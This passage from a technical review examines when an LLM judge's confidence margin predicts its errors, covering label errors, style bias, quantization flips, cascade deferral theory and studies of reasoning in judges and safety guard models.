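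Some of the apparent errors on HaluEval came from wrong labels. A member of the research team, who could not see the labels or the judges' verdicts, checked the disputed items in a subset of 240 answers. In 24 of the 26 cases where both JEV and GPT-6 had disagreed with the label, the evidence did not support the label. Correcting the labels reduced JEV's errors on the subset from 30 to 10. Wrong labels lower the AUROC because a correct, confident verdict then counts as a confident error. Before concluding that a judge is overconfident, a developer should check the labels on its most confident errors.

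### Difficulty measured by other judges

JEV produces both the confidence and the errors, so Li and colleagues also measured difficulty independently of JEV. For each of the 4,850 items, they counted how many of 13 language models, excluding JEV and GPT-6, got it wrong.

JEV's accuracy fell as more of the 13 models got an item wrong. It was 99.8% on the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, 95.5% where one or two were wrong, 71.9% where three to five were wrong, 40.8% where six to nine were wrong, and 9.6% on the 311 items that ten or more got wrong. GPT-6 did better in the middle of this range, with 85.0% where three to five models were wrong and 56.1% where six to nine were wrong, and the same as JEV at both ends.

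JEV made few errors that were unique to it. Of the 3,741 items that at least 12 of the 13 models got right, JEV missed 19 and GPT-6 missed 25. This supports the view that low confidence is a sign of difficulty, but only indirectly, because the count covers the items JEV got wrong, not the ones it was unsure about.

The hardest group needs a different explanation, because JEV and GPT-6 were each right on fewer than one in ten items, while guessing between the two choices would be right on about half. Either the labels are wrong, as the HaluEval check suggests for many of these items, or nearly all the models prefer the same wrong answer. A model that prefers a wrong answer may do so by a large margin, in which case the margin would not help identify the error.

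### When the worse answer is better written

The RM-Bench benchmark varies how an answer is written while keeping its content. Each prompt has a better answer and a worse one, both written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Li and colleagues gave JEV every combination of styles for 500 prompts, with each pair of answers in both orders, for 9,000 judgments.

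| Style of the two answers | Accuracy | AUROC | Errors at confidence 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is more elaborate | 89.4% | 0.870 | 14 of 909 (1.5%) |
| Both have the same style | 85.4% | 0.839 | 25 of 839 (3.0%) |
| Worse answer is more elaborate | 76.6% | 0.764 | 57 of 720 (7.9%) |

Making the worse answer more elaborate lowered JEV's accuracy and made its confidence a poorer predictor of its errors. Harder questions cannot explain the decline, because the table compares the same 500 prompts under different styles. Rewriting an answer may, however, change small details of its content. GPT-6 was much less affected, with accuracy falling from 91.8% when the styles matched to 90.1% when the worse answer was more elaborate.

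Style can turn a doubtful case into a confident error. Suppose the content of two answers favours the better one by 0.5 in log-probability. If their styles are equal, the judge picks the better answer with a confidence of 0.62, and a gate with a threshold of 0.7 escalates the case. Now suppose the worse answer is more polished, which adds 2.5 in its favour. It then leads by 2.0, the confidence is 0.88, and the gate accepts the wrong verdict. The margin is the sum of everything that affects the model's choice, relevant or not, so a strong irrelevant influence makes it larger.

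Most of JEV's confident errors on these pairs were just above the usual thresholds. At a confidence from 0.90 to 0.95, JEV was wrong on 26 of 151 pairs (17%) when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 7 of 136 (5%) when the styles matched. At 0.99 or above, it was wrong on 5 of 354. A threshold of 0.99 would therefore avoid most of these errors, but three quarters of the pairs would fall below it.

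The effect also depended on the subject. When the worse answer was more elaborate, JEV still chose correctly on 96.9% of pairs involving requests that a chatbot should refuse, but on only 67.6% of code pairs and 73.2% of mathematics pairs. A mistake in a long calculation is easier to miss than a refusal, which is visible in the text however elaborate the other answer is.

### When the text does not contain the answer

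On one kind of task, JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and colleagues took 200 chatbot responses of 20 to 400 words from HaluEval, half of which human annotators had marked as containing a false or invented claim. They asked JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 whether each response contained such a claim, without supplying any evidence. JEV was right on 53.5%, GPT-4.1 mini on 54.0% and GPT-5.4 on 56.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The models' average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC was 0.498, and the other two scored 0.482 and 0.510, where chance is 0.5.

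With 200 responses, each of these AUROCs could be off by about 0.08, which leaves room for a weak signal but not a useful one. Labeling errors may be part of the reason, since the researchers did not recheck the labels for this sample. The three judges did better when they had a document to compare with. On 400 news summaries shown with their source articles, JEV was right on 69.8% and had an AUROC of 0.689. The document may not account for all of the improvement, because the summaries also differ from the chatbot responses in content and in how they were labeled. GPT-4.1 mini was nearly as accurate on the summaries, at 69.0%, but had an AUROC of only 0.453.

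Human ratings can also depend on something outside the text, such as the raters' shared sense of what deserves a top grade. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested JEV on 5,003 human-labeled judgments from seven benchmarks. Most judgments placed a text on a scale, such as rating an essay's grammar from 1 to 5, and counted as correct only if JEV chose the raters' level. The AUROC for errors was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of the seven data sets that used scales, and 0.49 on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English.

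JEV gave the same level as the human raters on only 13.4% of the ELLIPSE ratings. The raters used the top two levels for 36.3% of the ratings, but JEV and each language model tested beside it used them for at most 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention. If so, JEV could have assigned high confidence to a 3 based on the written criteria, and that confidence would not have reflected its disagreement with the raters.

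The same study examined how three language models had judged the items on which JEV made its most confident errors, 12 from each of the seven data sets. Of the models' 252 verdicts on these 84 items, 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. If the models had erred independently, the expected share would have been 50.3%, based on how often each gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and label. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

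Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a confident verdict is right, and also weak evidence that the human label is right. On the data sets with several raters, 62 of the 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed, so another panel might have agreed with JEV on some of them. The other ten are harder to attribute to a doubtful label, because the raters were unanimous.

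JEV's confidence ranked errors less well in this study than in most of the tests by Li and colleagues. One likely reason is the scale, on which a judge can miss the human level by a single step with nothing in particular to lower its confidence. Rao and Callison-Burch also report AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86 for JEV on yes-or-no criteria, but those measure how well its probabilities separate criteria a text meets from those it doesn't, not how well its confidence ranks errors.

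### When wrong verdicts have the higher probability

In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found several judges whose wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than their correct ones. This is worse than any of the results so far, in which confidence at worst ranked errors no better than chance. The judges checked claims against evidence and returned an analysis and a yes-or-no verdict in JSON, a structured text format. The tests included 1,681 summaries from SummEval, checked against news articles, and 500 claims from FEVER, checked against Wikipedia passages.

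For GPT-4.1-mini, at least 99.4% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999, which left almost no variation to rank verdicts by. Three open-weight Qwen3.5 models had AUROCs between 0.325 and 0.494, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Qi and colleagues proposed scoring the written analysis instead of using token probabilities, and the table compares the two methods.

| Judge | SummEval, token probability | SummEval, analysis score | FEVER, token probability | FEVER, analysis score |
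|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.681 | 0.494 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.654 | 0.421 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.637 | 0.479 | 0.560 |

These numbers are a strong reason to test a probability from structured output before relying on it, but they are weaker evidence against the margin on a direct verdict. Qi and colleagues describe judges that write their analysis before the verdict, which would make these reasoned verdicts. But their sample prompt lists the answer field before the analysis field, so the order in the actual outputs is uncertain. They also measured only the probability of the printed answer, without adding the probabilities of different spellings or rescaling.

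The analysis score combines three main signals. *Step-verdict alignment* is the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its final verdict. *Claim-level margin* is the share of claims that fall on the majority side, so it is 1 when all claims fall on the same side and close to 0.5 when they are evenly split. The *evidence grounding score* is the share of quoted text in the analysis that appears in the source document, with longer quotations counting for more. A logistic regression combines these signals with the analysis's length and its counts of hedging words, negations and quotations. The score requires no further calls to the judge, but the regression needs labelled examples.

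These signals are based on the idea that a judge's written steps may contradict its verdict even when the verdict token has a probability near 1. On a private test of whether claims about job applicants were accurate, alignment averaged 0.925 for correct verdicts and 0.685 for wrong ones. But steps can also disagree for legitimate reasons, which lowers the score even when the verdict is correct. In one of the paper's examples, a judge confirms two of three claims, finds that the third is fabricated and correctly answers "no", because the rules require a "no" if any claim is fabricated.

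Simple word counts also account for much of the result. On GPT-4.1-mini, length and word counts alone had an AUROC of 0.629 on SummEval and 0.690 on FEVER, compared with 0.642 and 0.750 for all seven features together. Many errors were also hard to detect. In 59% of the FEVER errors, at least 80% of the judge's steps agreed with its wrong verdict.

The comparison with token probabilities is also somewhat unfair, because the regression used labels to set the direction of each signal, while the direction of the token probabilities was not fitted. Reversing a signal turns an AUROC of 0.325 into 0.675, which is higher than the analysis score of 0.637 for Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval. That reversal would not be reliable, since the same model was close to chance on FEVER. But an AUROC far below 0.5 is worth investigating. The judge may, for example, be most confident in the verdict it most often gets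 wrong, and computing the AUROC separately for "yes" and "no" verdicts would show whether it is.

Token probabilities were useful on some tests, even with this output format. On the private tests of text about job applicants, with about 476 examples each, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.840 for whether the text mentioned relevant skills and 0.716 for whether its claims were accurate. For whether the text made any claims about the applicant, they scored 0.912, compared with 0.806 for the analysis score, but the judge was right on 98.7% of those examples, so this result is based on only about six errors.

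### Small margins and unstable verdicts

A minor change to the model can also reverse a verdict with a small margin. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) measured this in *The Vulnerability Window* using quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They converted eight reward models and three LLM judges from 16-bit to 4-bit weights and compared the verdicts before and after. A reward model scores each answer separately, so its margin is the difference between two scores. For the LLM judges, the margin was the difference between the logits of "A" and "B", averaged over both presentation orders.

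The study treats quantization as random noise on the margin. If $m$ is the original margin and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the verdict flips is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A verdict with a margin of zero flips half the time. The probability falls to 16% when the margin equals $\sigma$, to 2.3% at $2\sigma$ and to 0.1% at $3\sigma$.

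Across the reward models, 89% to 100% of flips happened at margins below $2\sigma$. On pairs held out from the fitting, margin size separated flipped verdicts from stable ones with an AUROC of 0.927. The formula was less reliable, predicting too many flips for every reward model and far too few for the judge Qwen2.5-3B. Under one quantization method, Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6% of its verdicts, while the formula predicted 23.6%.

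Benchmark accuracy can hide these changes. A one-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.41% on RewardBench before quantization and 88.38% after it, although 119 of its 2,985 verdicts had flipped, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. Smaller models were more prone to these flips because more of their margins were small compared with the noise. In one family, the share of comparisons with margins below $2\sigma$ fell from 24.9% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 7.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

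Most verdicts below $2\sigma$ were correct before quantization, though (between 68% and 84%). Wrong verdicts flipped more often than correct ones. In the smallest model, under the coarsest quantization method, 30.7% of the wrong verdicts below $2\sigma$ flipped, compared with 16.1% of the correct ones. But there were so many more correct verdicts in that range that 332 verdicts changed from correct to wrong and only 137 changed from wrong to correct.

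This limits what a developer can learn without labels. Running a judge twice with slightly different numerical settings will show which verdicts are unstable, and most of them will have small margins, but it will not show how many of the unstable verdicts are wrong. A developer should also measure margins on the exact version of the model that will run in production, since a 4-bit copy can reverse the verdicts closest to the threshold.

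### Where the signal holds

A judge's accuracy does not show whether its confidence can be trusted. Li and colleagues later tested JEV on new pairs of correct and incorrect answers, 80 from each of five sources. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, JEV was right on 76.2% of pairs and its AUROC was 0.81. On IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit formatting instructions, it was right on 71.2%, but its AUROC was only 0.57. With so few pairs, either AUROC could be off by more than 0.1, but sampling error would not usually produce a difference this large.

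How well a small margin marks likely errors seems to depend more on why the judge errs than on how often. Confidence was most useful when the text contained the information the judge needed and the difficulty was in weighing it, as in ordinary preference comparisons and in checking short answers against evidence. When the judge weighs the considerations as nearly equal, its margin is small and it is more likely to be wrong. Confidence was less useful when a polished style favoured the wrong answer, and useless when the correct label depended on facts or rating conventions the judge did not have. In those cases, the information it did have could strongly favour the wrong verdict.

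On IFEval, JEV's confidence was below 0.9 on 80% of the pairs, including many that it got right. A gate would catch most of the errors but would also escalate most of the pairs. On the chatbot responses without evidence, JEV's confidence was high on most of its wrong verdicts, so a gate would accept them. The AUROC is poor in both cases, and only the confidence bands show which problem a judge has.

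A developer's test sample should therefore include cases that might mislead the judge, since a random sample of the expected workload may contain too few. For pairwise comparisons, the developer can take pairs where the better answer is known and make the worse one longer and more polished. For factual checks, the sample should include claims that the supplied evidence does not settle. For ratings on a scale, the developer can compare how often the judge and the human raters use each level, because a judge that almost never gives a top grade will miss most texts that deserve one, however confident it is.

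## Why a likely error is not always one that reasoning can repair

A small margin can show that a direct verdict is likely to be wrong, but not whether reasoning would produce a better one. In some low-margin cases the reasoned verdict is far more likely to be right, while in others it is no better than another guess.

### Repairs minus breakages

For a given case, let $c_0$ be the chance that the direct verdict is right and $c_1$ the chance that the reasoned verdict is right. The gain from escalating is $c_1 - c_0$. Both numbers include the chance that both verdicts are right, which cancels:

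$$c_1 - c_0 = P(\text{direct wrong, reasoned right}) - P(\text{direct right, reasoned wrong})$$

The expected gain from extra reasoning on a case is the chance that it corrects a wrong verdict (a repair) minus the chance that it makes a correct verdict wrong (a breakage). Over a group of cases, the gain is the number of repairs minus the number of breakages.

In Li and colleagues' study, JEV's confidence was below 0.6 on 214 items. JEV was right on 118 of them and GPT-6 on about 149. GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 items that JEV got wrong. The study does not report how many of JEV's correct verdicts GPT-6 would have changed to wrong ones, but these figures imply about 32.

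| | GPT-6 right | GPT-6 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV right | 86 | 32 | 118 |
| JEV wrong | 63 | 33 | 96 |
| Total | 149 | 65 | 214 |

Escalating all 214 items would repair 63 verdicts and break about 32, a net gain of 31 items or 14.5 percentage points. If the items are independent, the 95% interval for the net gain runs from about 12 to 50 items. Counting only the repairs would make the gain look about twice as large as it is.

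In one HaluEval case, escalation would have replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. The benchmark labels the answer "President López" a hallucination. JEV gave the same verdict with a probability of 0.81, so a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would have escalated the case. GPT-6 called the answer supported, with a probability of 0.95, because the evidence mentions Antonio López de Santa Anna. A human checker agreed with JEV because the evidence does not identify who carried out the act.

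Replacing correct verdicts with wrong ones matters most when the direct judge is already about as accurate as its replacement. On the 1,500 RewardBench pairs, with JEV's verdicts averaged over both orders, GPT-6 was right on 54 pairs that JEV got wrong and wrong on 60 that JEV got right, so escalating every pair would lose a net six correct verdicts. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs, judged in one order, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's errors and got only 9 pairs wrong that JEV had judged correctly.

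A reasoning judge can also be much worse than the judge it replaces. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, which matched the human raters on 47.1% of the ELLIPSE essay ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reasons before it answers, matched the raters on 52.8% of the ratings that the Decider got right and on only 9.4% of those it got wrong. Escalating everything to Gemini would therefore correct about 5% of all the ratings and introduce errors in about 22%. The Decider's confidence could not have helped choose which ratings to escalate, because its AUROC on these essays was 0.52, close to chance. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why the Decider did so much better than the other judges on this task.

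### When the margin is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for passing cases from one classifier to a more expensive one. Let an error have a loss of 1 and an escalation a cost of $k$. Accepting the direct verdict has an expected loss of $1 - c_0$, and escalating has an expected loss of $1 - c_1 + k$. The best rule therefore escalates a case when

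$$c_1 - c_0 > k$$

Chow's rule for declining to answer is the special case in which the second verdict is always right, so $c_1$ is 1 for every case and the decision depends only on $c_0$. When the gate decides wrongly, the loss is the difference between the gain and $k$, so mistakes near the boundary are small. With $k = 0.04$, accepting the first verdict on a case whose gain would have been 0.05 loses only 0.01.

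A gate that uses the margin estimates $c_0$ but not $c_1$. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that ranking cases by the true $c_0$ is still optimal at every budget if ranking them by $c_0 - c_1$ gives the same order. This holds when $c_1$ is the same for every case, or when it falls with $c_0$ but more slowly. If $c_1$ falls just as fast, the gain is the same for every case and the margin is useless for choosing between them. If it falls faster, the gate first picks the cases that gain least.

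Suppose the direct judge is right on 55% of ambiguous chat comparisons and 70% of logic puzzles, and its confidence matches these rates. With reasoning, it is still right on 55% of the chat comparisons but on 95% of the puzzles. A gate that escalates the least confident cases first will escalate every chat comparison, where reasoning gains nothing, before any puzzle, and may use up its budget doing so. Better calibration would not help, because the estimates of $c_0$ are already correct.

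On the items that Li and colleagues pooled, the condition held on average. As JEV's confidence fell, GPT-6's accuracy fell more slowly than JEV's, so the gain rose from zero to 14.5 points. But on the hardest items, which nearly all the other models got wrong, GPT-6 had no lead over JEV, because $c_1$ had fallen as far as $c_0$.

Jitkrittum and colleagues created failures of this kind with image classifiers. In one experiment, the first model recognized every class in the ImageNet image collection, and the second was a larger model trained on all the dog images but only a few of the others. The confidence gate kept sending non-dog images to the second model, which classified them badly. When the second model had been trained on all the images, the gate did about as well as a rule that also used the second model's confidence.

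A language model can judge some subjects much better than others. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's quick verdicts were right on 95.9% of mathematics solutions but 58.7% of general-reasoning answers. Escalating uncertain general-reasoning questions to a judge like this would probably replace many correct verdicts with wrong ones.

In another experiment, the researchers gave random labels to the training images from some classes. Many of the low-confidence images were then ones that the second model could classify no better than the first, so the gate wasted its budget on them. In a third experiment, they trained both models on data with many examples of some classes and few of others, then tested them on a balanced set. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the first model's confidence did not predict which images would benefit from the larger model.

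A learned gate did better in all three settings. The gate was a small network trained on held-out images to predict, from the first model's probabilities, where the second model would be right and the first wrong. Training such a gate requires labelled cases with verdicts from both models, and the gate can overfit. When the dog specialist's training also included 8% of the other images, one learned rule fitted its training set well but failed on new images.

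The method may not transfer easily to a two-label judge. An image classifier with 100 classes returns 100 probabilities, which indicate what kind of image it was given. A two-label judge returns only a verdict and one independent number. A network could learn from these to skip extra reasoning at the very lowest margins, but it would need other inputs, such as the subject of the question, to distinguish a logic puzzle from an ambiguous chat comparison with the same margin.

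### Verdicts to read and verdicts to derive

Low-margin cases fall into four kinds. The answer may follow from the text, but only after several steps. The judge may lack a fact it needs. The label may be ambiguous or wrong. Or a second judge may share the first one's error. Reasoning has a clear way to help only in the first case.

Li and colleagues compared JEV with GPT-6 by skill, combining items from several benchmarks. The comparison covers all items, not just those with small margins.

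| Skill | Items | JEV | GPT-6 | GPT-6's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 1,272 | 86.1% | 83.9% | −2.2 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 1,209 | 96.5% | 94.5% | −2.1 |
| Factuality, with evidence | 3,000 | 87.3% | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| Expert knowledge | 143 | 83.9% | 90.9% | 7.0 |
| Code | 1,302 | 78.8% | 91.7% | 12.9 |
| Mathematics | 1,179 | 81.8% | 96.2% | 14.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 98 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 27.6 |

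JEV kept up with the other judge when the verdict was evident from the text, but fell behind when reaching it required reasoning. Its small leads on chat quality and refusals are within sampling error. The same split appeared within coding. Both judges were right at least 99% of the time on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bugs are visible in the text, but JEV trailed by 21.4 points on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the judge has to trace what the code does.

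One JudgeBench question asks how far a parachutist falls before reaching 95% of terminal speed. With a mass of 80 kg and a drag coefficient of 0.27, the answer is

$$h = -\frac{m \ln(1 - 0.95^2)}{2k} = 344.9 \text{ metres}$$

where $m$ is the mass and $k$ here is the drag coefficient. One response reached 345 metres through a flawed derivation, and the other ended at 270 metres. GPT-6 chose the 345-metre response with a probability of 0.94. JEV gave the wrong response a probability of 0.91, so a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted the error on that call. A verdict can need a derivation without having a small margin.

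These gaps do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-6 is a different model and may also have more knowledge. Reasoning also does not guarantee a better verdict. At low reasoning effort, Qwen3.8 27B judged 74.3% of the JudgeBench pairs correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 76.0%, both below JEV's 78.6%. A developer could easily lose accuracy by sending JEV's uncertain cases to one of these models just because it reasons.

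The gain can change sign when only the writing style changes. On RM-Bench chat pairs, JEV was 10.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 when the better answer was more elaborate, and 9.1 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate. JEV's bias toward elaborate answers probably helped it in the first case and hurt it in the second. A judge without that bias will correct verdicts where style is misleading, but it will also reverse some correct verdicts where style favors the better answer.

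### Missing facts and doubtful labels

Reasoning can combine facts that are in the prompt or that the model has learned, but it cannot supply a fact that is in neither. That is probably why GPT-5.4, with low reasoning effort, did barely better than JEV on the chatbot responses without evidence. In such cases, a more knowledgeable model or a search for evidence might help more than longer reasoning by the same model.

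Doubtful labels also limit $c_1$. When two answers are equally good, an accurate judge should be unsure and have a small margin. If the benchmark marks one of them correct more or less arbitrarily, every judge will agree with the label about half the time. The gate will keep selecting these cases, but extra reasoning will not raise the score on them.

Human checks by Li and colleagues suggest that many of the errors that reasoning appears unable to repair are bad labels or questions without a single right answer. In a subset of 990 items, JEV and GPT-6 both disagreed with the label on 55. The checkers upheld the label on 9 of these and sided with the judges on 30, including the 24 mislabelled HaluEval answers. They could not settle the other 16, often because both responses were acceptable.

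Bad labels can also make reasoning look harmful. On JudgeBench, the checkers confirmed 56 of GPT-6's 60 repairs and could not settle the other 4. Of its 9 apparent breakages, they confirmed 1, agreed with GPT-6 on 1 and could not settle 7. The checks did not cover most of JEV's least confident items, so bad labels may also have inflated the estimate of 32 breakages among them. A developer who finds many breakages should check a sample by hand before attributing them to the reasoning judge.

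Rating scales also create ambiguity, because a judge cannot work out from an essay how an average between two levels was rounded. For ELLIPSE, Rao and Callison-Burch averaged the human ratings and rounded the result to the nearest level. The average fell exactly halfway between two levels for 46.8% of the labels, and they rounded these averages up. If they had rounded them down, the Decider's ratings would have been almost exactly equal to the labels on average, instead of 0.46 levels below them.

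### Errors that both judges make

When two judges prefer the same wrong answer, passing the case from one to the other doesn't correct the error. The overlap that Rao and Callison-Burch found between JEV's most confident errors and those of the language models extends to JEV's errors in general. On six of the seven data sets that used scales, the language models repeated JEV's wrong verdicts 19 to 34 percentage points more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. On ELLIPSE, the excess was 8.6 points.

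More reasoning did not reduce the overlap between the models' errors and JEV's. At high reasoning effort, the models repeated 97.2% of JEV's most confident errors, compared with 96.0% at their default settings. If these errors had come from too little reasoning, the models should have repeated fewer of them at high effort. The result fits better with the models and JEV sharing an interpretation of the criteria that differs from the raters', although shared training data could have the same effect.

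The overlap was greatest where JEV was most confident. In its top confidence band, the models repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of its errors, depending on the data set, compared with the 33.6% to 63.7% expected if errors were independent. This favors a gate in one respect, because the confident errors it accepts are mostly ones the more expensive judge would also have made. Accepting them therefore loses little compared with escalating everything. The more expensive judge is less likely to share the errors that the gate escalates.

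Shared errors also limit how far a cascade can improve on its second judge. The two differ only on the cases that the gate accepts, so

$$\text{correct}_{\text{cascade}} - \text{correct}_{\text{second judge}} = R - W$$

where $R$ is the number of accepted cases that only the first judge gets right, and $W$ the number that only the second judge would have got right. When the judges err together, both numbers are small. In the best cascade that Rao and Callison-Burch found for each data set with scales, $R$ was at most 14. Such a cascade can save money, but it has almost no room to be more accurate than its second judge.

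If there are only two labels, a second judge that doesn't repeat the first judge's error must have corrected it, but on a five-point scale it may have chosen a different wrong level. A low rate of repeated errors is therefore weaker evidence of repairs on scales, and the developer has to count the repairs directly.

### Safety verdicts with and without reasoning

Comparisons between JEV and GPT-6 mix the effect of reasoning with other differences between the models. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tried to isolate the effect of reasoning in guard models, which judge whether a prompt or a chatbot's reply is harmful. Na trained two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 127,465 examples, one to write out its reasoning before the verdict and one to give only the verdict. Na scored both by F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are harmful with the share of harmful cases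 that the guard flags.

Averaged over public safety tests and three training runs, Llama's F1 was 81.35 out of 100 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that writes no text, and it scored 82.90. LeanGuard has a different architecture and newer pretraining, so comparing Llama with and without reasoning gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

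Na supports the result with an argument from information theory. Let $X$ be the input, $R$ the reasoning and $Y$ the correct label. The model produces $R$ from $X$ alone, so once $X$ is known, $R$ contains no further information about $Y$:

$$I(Y; R \mid X) = 0$$

This is also true of long multiplication. The product of 347 and 589 depends only on the two numbers, so the written working adds no information about it, yet few people can get the answer, 204,383, without writing out the working. Reasoning can make an answer easier to compute even when the input already determines it. Na acknowledges this, so the case against reasoning rests on measurements.

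Na sampled the reasoning several times for each input and took a majority vote, which changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na takes this as a sign that the reasoning justifies a verdict the model has already reached. But a model that carefully worked out every answer would also reach the same verdict each time. Testing whether reasoning changes a decision requires comparing the reasoned verdict with the verdict the same model gives without reasoning.

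The other measurement used a linear probe, a classifier that reads the network's internal activations. Na fitted the probe at the point where the model gives its verdict, then applied it earlier in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the verdict. This is better evidence that the model leaned towards its verdict early, but the overall figure could have stayed flat while individual cases moved in opposite directions.

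Neither measurement is broken down by margin, which a gate uses to choose cases for extra reasoning. Verdict changes on 5% of all inputs would be a small effect if they were spread evenly. But if they all fell within the 10% of inputs with the smallest margins, and a gate escalated that 10%, reasoning would change half of the escalated verdicts. F1 scores could also be equal because reasoning corrected some verdicts and made others wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

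Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, found that reasoning helped mostly on tests with custom policies, which the guard had to apply as written even when they contradicted its training. A policy might allow slurs in a game, for example, or graphic descriptions in legal work. They also used standard safety tests. They trained one version of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, one without reasoning, and a dual-mode version on a mixture of both. A marker in the prompt switched the dual-mode version's reasoning on or off. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

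| Model | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run without reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Trained and run with reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

The dual-mode model is the closest match to a gate because the same network gives verdicts with and without reasoning. On the standard tests, turning reasoning on made no difference. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from training on reasoning, since the dual-mode model beat the ordinary guard even with reasoning off. On the custom policies, reasoning added a small gain of 0.013, about twice the typical variation between repeated runs.

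Longer reasoning also helped on the custom policies but not on the standard tests. A model trained to write one sentence of reasoning matched full-length reasoning on the standard tests, at 0.841, but scored 0.854 on the custom policies, compared with 0.878 for full-length reasoning. Applying an unfamiliar rule to a particular case can take more steps than recognizing a familiar kind of harm. The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because Na also expects reasoning to help in these circumstances, naming policies with several steps, combinations of rules, and decisions that require looking something up.

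### When the judge already has the answer

Quick verdicts on mathematics succeeded in *SLMJury*, while JEV had a large deficit on the same subject, but the tasks were different. The *SLMJury* judges had the reference answer, so they could often decide by comparing two final numbers. JEV had no reference and had to work out which solution was correct. The subject is therefore a poor guide to whether reasoning will help, because the same problem can need a derivation in one set-up and a simple comparison in another.

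This does not explain all of the *SLMJury* results. The judges also had the reference answer on WinoGrande, the pronoun test, where reasoning greatly improved Qwen3-4B's verdicts. Laddha and colleagues suggest that pronouns are hard to resolve in ten tokens, but a judge with the correct answer should not need to resolve the pronoun again. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B may have had trouble identifying which option the student had chosen. Giving the judge the student's final choice separately would test this.

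The study also shows that a prompt can make a reasoning judge change correct verdicts to wrong ones. When the researchers told Phi-4-mini to be strict, the accuracy of its quick verdicts fell from 88.2% to 86.9%, while that of its reasoned verdicts fell from 87.6% to 75.7%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the larger fall to the judge second-guessing correct answers. A longer response gives such an instruction more chances to affect the verdict, so whenever developers change the reasoning prompt, they should recount how many verdicts reasoning corrects and how many it makes wrong.

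## Experiments that send low-margin cases to reasoning

An experimenter needs both a direct and a reasoned verdict on every case to test whether the margin shows which cases reasoning would help. The experimenter can then simulate a gate at any threshold by using the direct verdict when the margin is above the threshold and the reasoned verdict when it is below, and counting how many of those verdicts are right.

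### What a fair test compares

A random-escalation baseline has to match the gate in either the number of cases escalated or the amount of computation, and the two measures can give quite different baselines. Suppose a judge writes 200 tokens of reasoning on each of 50 easy cases and 800 on each of 50 hard ones. Escalating the 50 hard cases takes 40,000 tokens, which would cover about 80 cases chosen at random. Li and colleagues matched their random baseline to the gate in dollars instead of calls for this reason.

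The three accuracies also show where the gain from reasoning falls. Let $D$ be the accuracy of the direct verdicts, $R$ that of the reasoned verdicts and $G$ that of the gate, all on the same cases, and let $r$ be the share escalated. The gate differs from the direct verdicts only on the escalated cases, and from the reasoned verdicts only on the accepted ones, so

$$\text{gain on escalated cases} = \frac{G-D}{r}, \qquad \text{gain on accepted cases} = \frac{R-G}{1-r}$$

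The second figure is the gain lost where the gate accepted direct verdicts. If the two figures are equal, the gate selected cases no better than chance would.

The upper limit on a gate's accuracy is that of an oracle, an imaginary gate with access to the correct verdicts. It equals the share of cases in which the direct verdict, the reasoned verdict or both are right. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use an oracle that sends a case to reasoning whenever the direct verdict is wrong. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, use one that does so only when the direct verdict is wrong and the reasoned verdict is right. Both oracles reach the same accuracy, but the second needs less reasoning because it skips the cases in which both verdicts are wrong.

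### Four signals on seven question sets

Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested gates on 10,043 questions from seven sets, covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science, law-school admission tests and short mystery stories. Most questions were multiple choice. They compared four signals, all computed from the direct answer:

- The *margin* was the difference in plain probability between the two most likely predictions.
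- *Perplexity* was the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. For a one-token answer this is simply one divided by its probability, so on multiple-choice questions it is nearly the same signal as the margin.
- *P(True)* came from a second pass, in which the model saw its own answer and had to say whether it was true or false. The score was the probability of "true".
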